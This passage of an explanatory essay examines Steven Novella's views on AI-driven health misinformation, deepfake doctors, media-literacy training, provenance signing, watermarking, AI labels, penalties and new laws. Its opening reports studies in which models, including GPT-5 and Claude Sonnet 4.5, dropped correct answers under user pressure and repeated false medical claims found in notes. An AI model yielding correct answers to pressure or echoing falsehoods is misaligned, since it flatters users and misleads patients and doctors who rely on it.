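| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |

Under pressure, GPT-5 changed its diagnoses much less often than GPT-4o did, but it still changed most of its answers to the research questions. About 71% of its first answers to those questions were right, and it changed 88.4% of the right ones but 68.4% of the wrong ones, so the pressure did more harm than good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers very easily, but it was the only one of the ten models more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

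Kim and colleagues measured how models respond to pressure, not whether they accept a false premise at the start. All three companies have since released newer models. The results still support Novella's suspicion about Ullman, because a believer who keeps arguing can often get a model to change its answer.

A model may repeat a false claim even if the user doesn't argue for it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarizes a study, published in February 2026, that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media posts. A doctor who asked for a summary of such a note might get the error back without having suggested it.

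### Bulk and carelessness

Ullman wanted a particular answer, but others spread falsehoods because they don't check their facts. In July 2025 Novella wrote on the NeuroLogica Blog that AI makes it easy to do a barely passable job of most creative or tedious tasks, and that some people will try to make money from the results. People usually call this material AI slop, meaning low-quality AI content produced cheaply and in bulk.

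His most serious example was the Kennedy commission's report. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS revealed that the report cited nonexistent studies. Novella inferred that a junior employee had used AI to generate portions of it. He gave no direct evidence, but the Washington Post had found that some of the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software leaves behind. Somebody almost certainly used a chatbot to collect references, but that doesn't show that AI wrote any of the text. The White House admitted only to formatting problems.

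Novella was more troubled by how little uproar the report caused, which he took as a sign that people already accepted this sort of laziness. That was his impression, though national newspapers did cover the story. His complaint about the citations doesn't depend on who or what invented them, since anyone who looked them up would have found that they didn't exist.

Someone who sets out to deceive can work just as fast. In *Misinformation is pervasive, and AI will turbocharge it* (Science-Based Medicine, 2023), Gavura described an early experiment in which Australian researchers asked ChatGPT for blog posts against vaccines and in favour of vaping, with invented references and testimonials. They had 17,000 words in about an hour. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots wouldn't produce such posts. Gavura didn't find the posts very convincing, but he was impressed by how many there were.

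By 2026 people were using AI-made health advice to make money. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts, in English and Spanish, that published such advice and steered readers towards supplements, guides and books. The accounts had 81.5 million followers in total, counting people once for each account they followed. AI-generated characters posed as doctors on 36.2% of the accounts. All 29 Spanish-language accounts with a doctor as their avatar published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% made unsupported claims about cancer.

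Some of it was as careless as Novella would expect. One account called itself "Dra Barbara" but had a profile picture labelled "Dr K. Smith". Such carelessness doesn't seem to have put viewers off. A "Dr Alejandro Gómez" told them that four fruits starve cancer cells and offered an ebook to anyone who commented "NATURAL". Many did, and one thanked the doctor for his advice. Maldita.es found no evidence that Dr Gómez exists, so there may be no real doctor to object to the use of his likeness.

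## What defences does he propose, and do they work?

Novella wants people to learn how to protect themselves, but he expects more from governments and technology companies. He made this case most fully on the NeuroLogica Blog in July 2024, after reading news coverage of the faked Hilary Jones video. Most articles told readers to look closely at a suspicious clip, leave a doubtful comment and report the account. Novella found this advice fatalistic. He thinks society should always use both education and regulation, but he also thinks appeals to personal responsibility have had little success with litter, public health or carbon emissions. He wrote that nobody can expect 300 million Americans to always do the right thing.

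### The personal responsibility burden

Novella coined the term "personal responsibility burden" for the mental energy people spend each day looking after themselves. To show how large it could get, he imagined a country with no regulation. People would have to find out for themselves whether each medicine worked and each bridge was safe. Every industry would have the time and money to craft good scams, and each customer would have to fend off thousands of them. Customers could consult consumer groups, but industries would set up fake ones. If customers then paid for honest experts, they would have reinvented government, but without its "teeth".

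A hypothetical example shows why the imbalance matters. Suppose a careful person meets ten scams a day and sees through 999 out of every 1,000. Their chance of falling for none of the 3,650 scams they meet in a year is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 3%. If phone companies and platforms blocked nine scams out of ten, the chance would rise to about 69%. To do as well through training alone, the same person would have to cut their error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Real scams resemble one another, so the attempts aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but Novella's point still holds. He wrote that scammers try him every day and that even he is sometimes caught off guard by a new trick.

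Regulators make mistakes too, and a government that can remove false content can also remove true content it dislikes. Novella says rules should be minimal, transparent, evidence-based and self-correcting, with some way to measure whether each one's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This deals with honest error better than with censorship, which he didn't discuss in the post. Officials who want to silence critics have no reason to correct a rule that helps them. Novella had reason for concern, since in 2019 he had quoted the Texas Republican Party's 2012 platform, which opposed teaching critical thinking. Politicians who hold that view would help write any rules on misinformation. Keeping the rules minimal is the best protection he offers against them, because officials can do less damage with narrow powers.

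### Does training work?

Novella advises individuals to trace claims to their source and check them, as skeptics routinely do. In a May 2019 post on the NeuroLogica Blog, he also told readers to notice when somebody is playing on their fear, greed or tribal loyalty. He praised Finland, where students are assigned to make their own fake news, and compared the assignment to learning magic tricks, which teaches people how easily they can fool others. He cautioned that results from a small, homogeneous country might not carry over to the United States.

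*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested sustained teaching of this kind with about 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Half could attend four 90-minute classes on health misinformation over 14 weeks, and the others got lessons in conversational English. Afterwards, the students assigned to the misinformation classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher at telling true health claims from false ones, enough to put an average student ahead of about 63% of the English group.

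Four months later the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students and found that the gain had lasted, with a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The students had also become better at judging political news, which the classes hadn't covered. At first they were slightly more doubtful of true claims too, but that effect had disappeared by the second survey. Only about one participant in ten owned a mobile phone, and the classes dealt with rumours such as cow urine curing COVID-19, so the trial can't show whether the students would cope with AI video.

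Shorter courses have done worse. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites an hour-long, in-person training session in India that produced no measurable improvement, and notes that gains in media literacy fade without reinforcement. These findings support Novella's remark that public service announcements can't solve the problem, and they suggest that effective education would be expensive.

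Training could also make people distrust everything. Somebody who rejects every headline will catch all the false ones without having learned anything, so researchers measure the ability to tell true from false separately from the tendency to answer "false". In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues did this for 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. The experiments used games and videos that teach common manipulation tricks. Both improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more distrustful overall. In Bad News, the best-known game of this type, the player gains followers by publishing fake news, which is similar to the Finnish assignment.

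AI-written claims seem harder to train people for. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One group learned the persuasion strategies that false claims tend to use, with a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Everyone then rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o had written all the false ones. The trained group separated true from false by only 0.23 points more than people with no training, which was not statistically significant (d = 0.15). On topics they found unfamiliar, the advantage was 0.42 points, though the uncertainty range was wide, from almost zero to 0.80. All five groups believed the true claims about equally.

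So training improves judgement a little without making people cynical, which is about what Novella expects. But these experiments mostly used text, and nobody can judge a good deepfake by its style. His advice to trace a clip to its source should hold up better, but tracing takes time, and few people will do it for every clip they scroll past.

### Signing real pictures and marking fake ones

In July 2019, on the NeuroLogica Blog, Novella put most of his hope in technology that proves a video is real. He suggested that phones could stamp genuine recordings and, by default, might block anything without a stamp unless it passed a quick forensic check. By July 2025 he was asking AI companies to mark what their software makes, which would identify AI-generated content rather than genuine recordings.

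A camera that signs its pictures works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected chip inside the camera and publishes a matching public key.
2. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. The camera uses the secret key to sign the hash, and attaches the signature to the file along with details such as the time.
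4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks it against the signature with the public key, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If the hashes don't match, someone has changed the file. Editing software can add its own signed record, so a newspaper can crop a picture without losing its history. The main industry standard for this provenance data is C2PA, named after the coalition that wrote it. According to The FAIK Files, a podcast about AI deception, C2PA relies on signed credentials and a trust list, not a blockchain.

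Watermarking relies instead on the AI company, whose software puts a visible logo on the picture or changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern the company's detector can find. Novella would also accept metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the picture, as long as an ordinary user could read it easily.

Signatures are hard to forge, but a screenshot of a signed photograph is a new file without the signature, and a platform that recompresses uploads may discard it too. Someone can also get a signed picture of a deepfake by photographing it on a screen. Novella's idea of blocking unstamped video by default would have blocked nearly all video filmed on older phones. It could also endanger a witness to police violence if the stamp identified the phone's owner.

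Watermarks fail when somebody removes them or never adds them. OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025 with a visible logo and hidden credentials in every video. According to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*, people were posting tutorials on removing the logo within a week. OpenAI soon offered developers a better version, Sora 2 Pro, whose videos had no visible watermark. Open models are even harder to control, because people can run them on their own computers and delete the code that adds a mark. A law requiring companies to watermark their output won't stop a swindler who has downloaded a model from doing this.

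Partial labelling can even help swindlers. If half of 100 videos are made by AI and 90% of those keep their labels, 55 videos are unlabelled, and only five of them are fake. Viewers would be right to trust an unlabelled video more than before, since the chance that it is AI has fallen from 50% to 9%. But the five fakes are likely to include the ones whose makers had a reason to remove the label.

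Novella never expected technology to eliminate deepfakes. In 2019 he described detection as an arms race, in which each new detector helps forgers improve. He also said news outlets should never show fake videos, even to report on them. The later deepfake experiments support this advice, because viewers who had read a warning still judged the accused more harshly. A reporter could instead describe the video or show a single frame with "fake" written across it.

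### What readers make of an AI label

Even a label that stays on may not have the effect Novella wants. *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with 433 people in China. The researchers had GPT-4 turn material from an official rumour-debunking site into eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four misleading, all about food safety or disease. The researchers randomly added a red notice to some posts saying that AI had generated the content. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

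The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of the misleading ones. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (F = 213.91, p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which gives false claims some authority, but that they give accurate explanations less credit than they would give a human expert's.

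The notice may simply have made readers less sure of themselves. That would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle, because the researchers had chosen accurate posts that people found credible in a pretest (above 3.5) and misleading ones that people mostly didn't (between 1.5 and 2.5). The experiment also used only eight posts, and the researchers think Chinese readers may be more favourable to AI than Western ones. Earlier studies had often found that AI labels lower trust in true and false content alike, which would not help readers much either.

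One problem with a general AI label is that content made by AI isn't necessarily false. A health service may use AI to illustrate sound advice, and people can write false posts without it. In the deepfake experiments, by contrast, viewers read that the video itself was fake, and their belief in it dropped considerably. Novella wrote in 2019 that this kind of warning should follow a fake video everywhere. It is more useful than a general AI label, but someone has to check each video first.

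### How large should the penalty be?

In 2019 Novella suggested that posting a known deepfake of someone might count as libel per se, in which the victim doesn't have to prove harm, but he had no firm opinion and wanted legal scholars to debate it. By July 2024 he wanted courts to act quickly against frauds such as fake doctors selling pills, with punitive damages greater than any possible profit and prison as an option. His position changed less than it seems to have, because in 2019 he was thinking mostly about politics and reputations, where punishment raises questions of free speech, while courts already send people to prison for fraud.

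His rule on damages is too weak if courts apply it literally. Consider a fraud that earns $100,000, and suppose the authorities catch one such fraudster in 20. A penalty of $110,000 is more than the profit, but on average it costs each fraudster only $5,500, so the fraud still pays very well. To deter somebody who cares only about money, the penalty P has to satisfy

P × 1/20 > $100,000

which means more than $2 million. Novella also wrote that getting caught should be "ruinous", and that is closer to what the arithmetic demands.

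Few small swindlers have $2 million, though, and a court can't deter them with a fine they will never pay. That is the best argument for his suggestion of prison. Catching more of them would also help, since a penalty above $400,000 would be enough if the authorities caught one in four. Faster removal would help too. If a platform took the video down before it had earned more than $10,000, the necessary penalty would fall to $200,000, even if only one in 20 were caught. None of this works on a seller in a country that won't cooperate. But courts can reach platforms' offices and bank accounts, so the platforms' duties are at least as important as punishing individuals.

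### Who decides what is false?

In July 2025, on the NeuroLogica Blog, Novella proposed requiring services that host content to filter out or tag deepfakes. He thought AI-made misinformation would be "more tricky". He admitted that there is no easy answer to who decides what counts as misinformation, and that the technology giants had been eager to give up the job. He asked for a workable compromise but didn't say what it would be.

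Novella could have made more of the difference between consent and truth. When someone uses a doctor's face to sell a probiotic, a platform can ask the doctor whether he agreed, without deciding whether the probiotic works. When someone posts a false claim about vaccines under their own name, somebody has to judge the science. The censorship objection is therefore strong against a general ban on misinformation but fairly weak against a ban on impersonation. Even impersonation rules need exceptions, because Novella's wish that nobody should make a deepfake of you without permission would, as he worded it, forbid satirical deepfakes of a president.

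### What the law now requires

Several of his proposals have become law in some form. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output in a way software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. In 2025 Novella also backed bans on some content, such as child sexual abuse material. An EU ban on apps that make fake nudes and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

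American law is patchier. Many states recognize a right of publicity, which limits commercial use of someone's name or likeness without permission. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It doesn't help a doctor whose face appears in a supplement advertisement. In spring 2026, Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* reported that California already required disclosure in AI-generated advertisements and was debating an explicit ban on doctor deepfakes.

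In July 2025, Novella called for a right over one's own image. Denmark's government had gone further a month earlier, proposing to change copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face and voice. The proposal made an exception for parody and satire.

The American Medical Association (AMA) published seven principles in April 2026 that closely resemble Novella's proposals. It wants a ban on impersonating doctors without clear consent, as well as labels, watermarks, rapid removal and stronger enforcement by federal agencies. Consent would have to be separate and revocable, so a hospital couldn't bury it in an employment contract. Henry explains in *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem* that doctors themselves should not have to watch for fakes. This applies Novella's idea of a personal responsibility burden to the victims of impersonation. The AMA's chief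 executive, John Whyte, made the same case for viewers when he told Axios that the public shouldn't have to be detectives.

Novella is tougher on penalties than the AMA, which doesn't say how large they should be. Software security, not fakes, prompted the call for international standards he made on the NeuroLogica Blog in April 2026.

The AMA's plan, unlike Novella's, also covers invented doctors such as "Dr Alejandro Gómez". It would prohibit AI-generated content from using the titles of health professionals, so a platform could remove content featuring Dr Gómez without having to find a real person whose face had been used.
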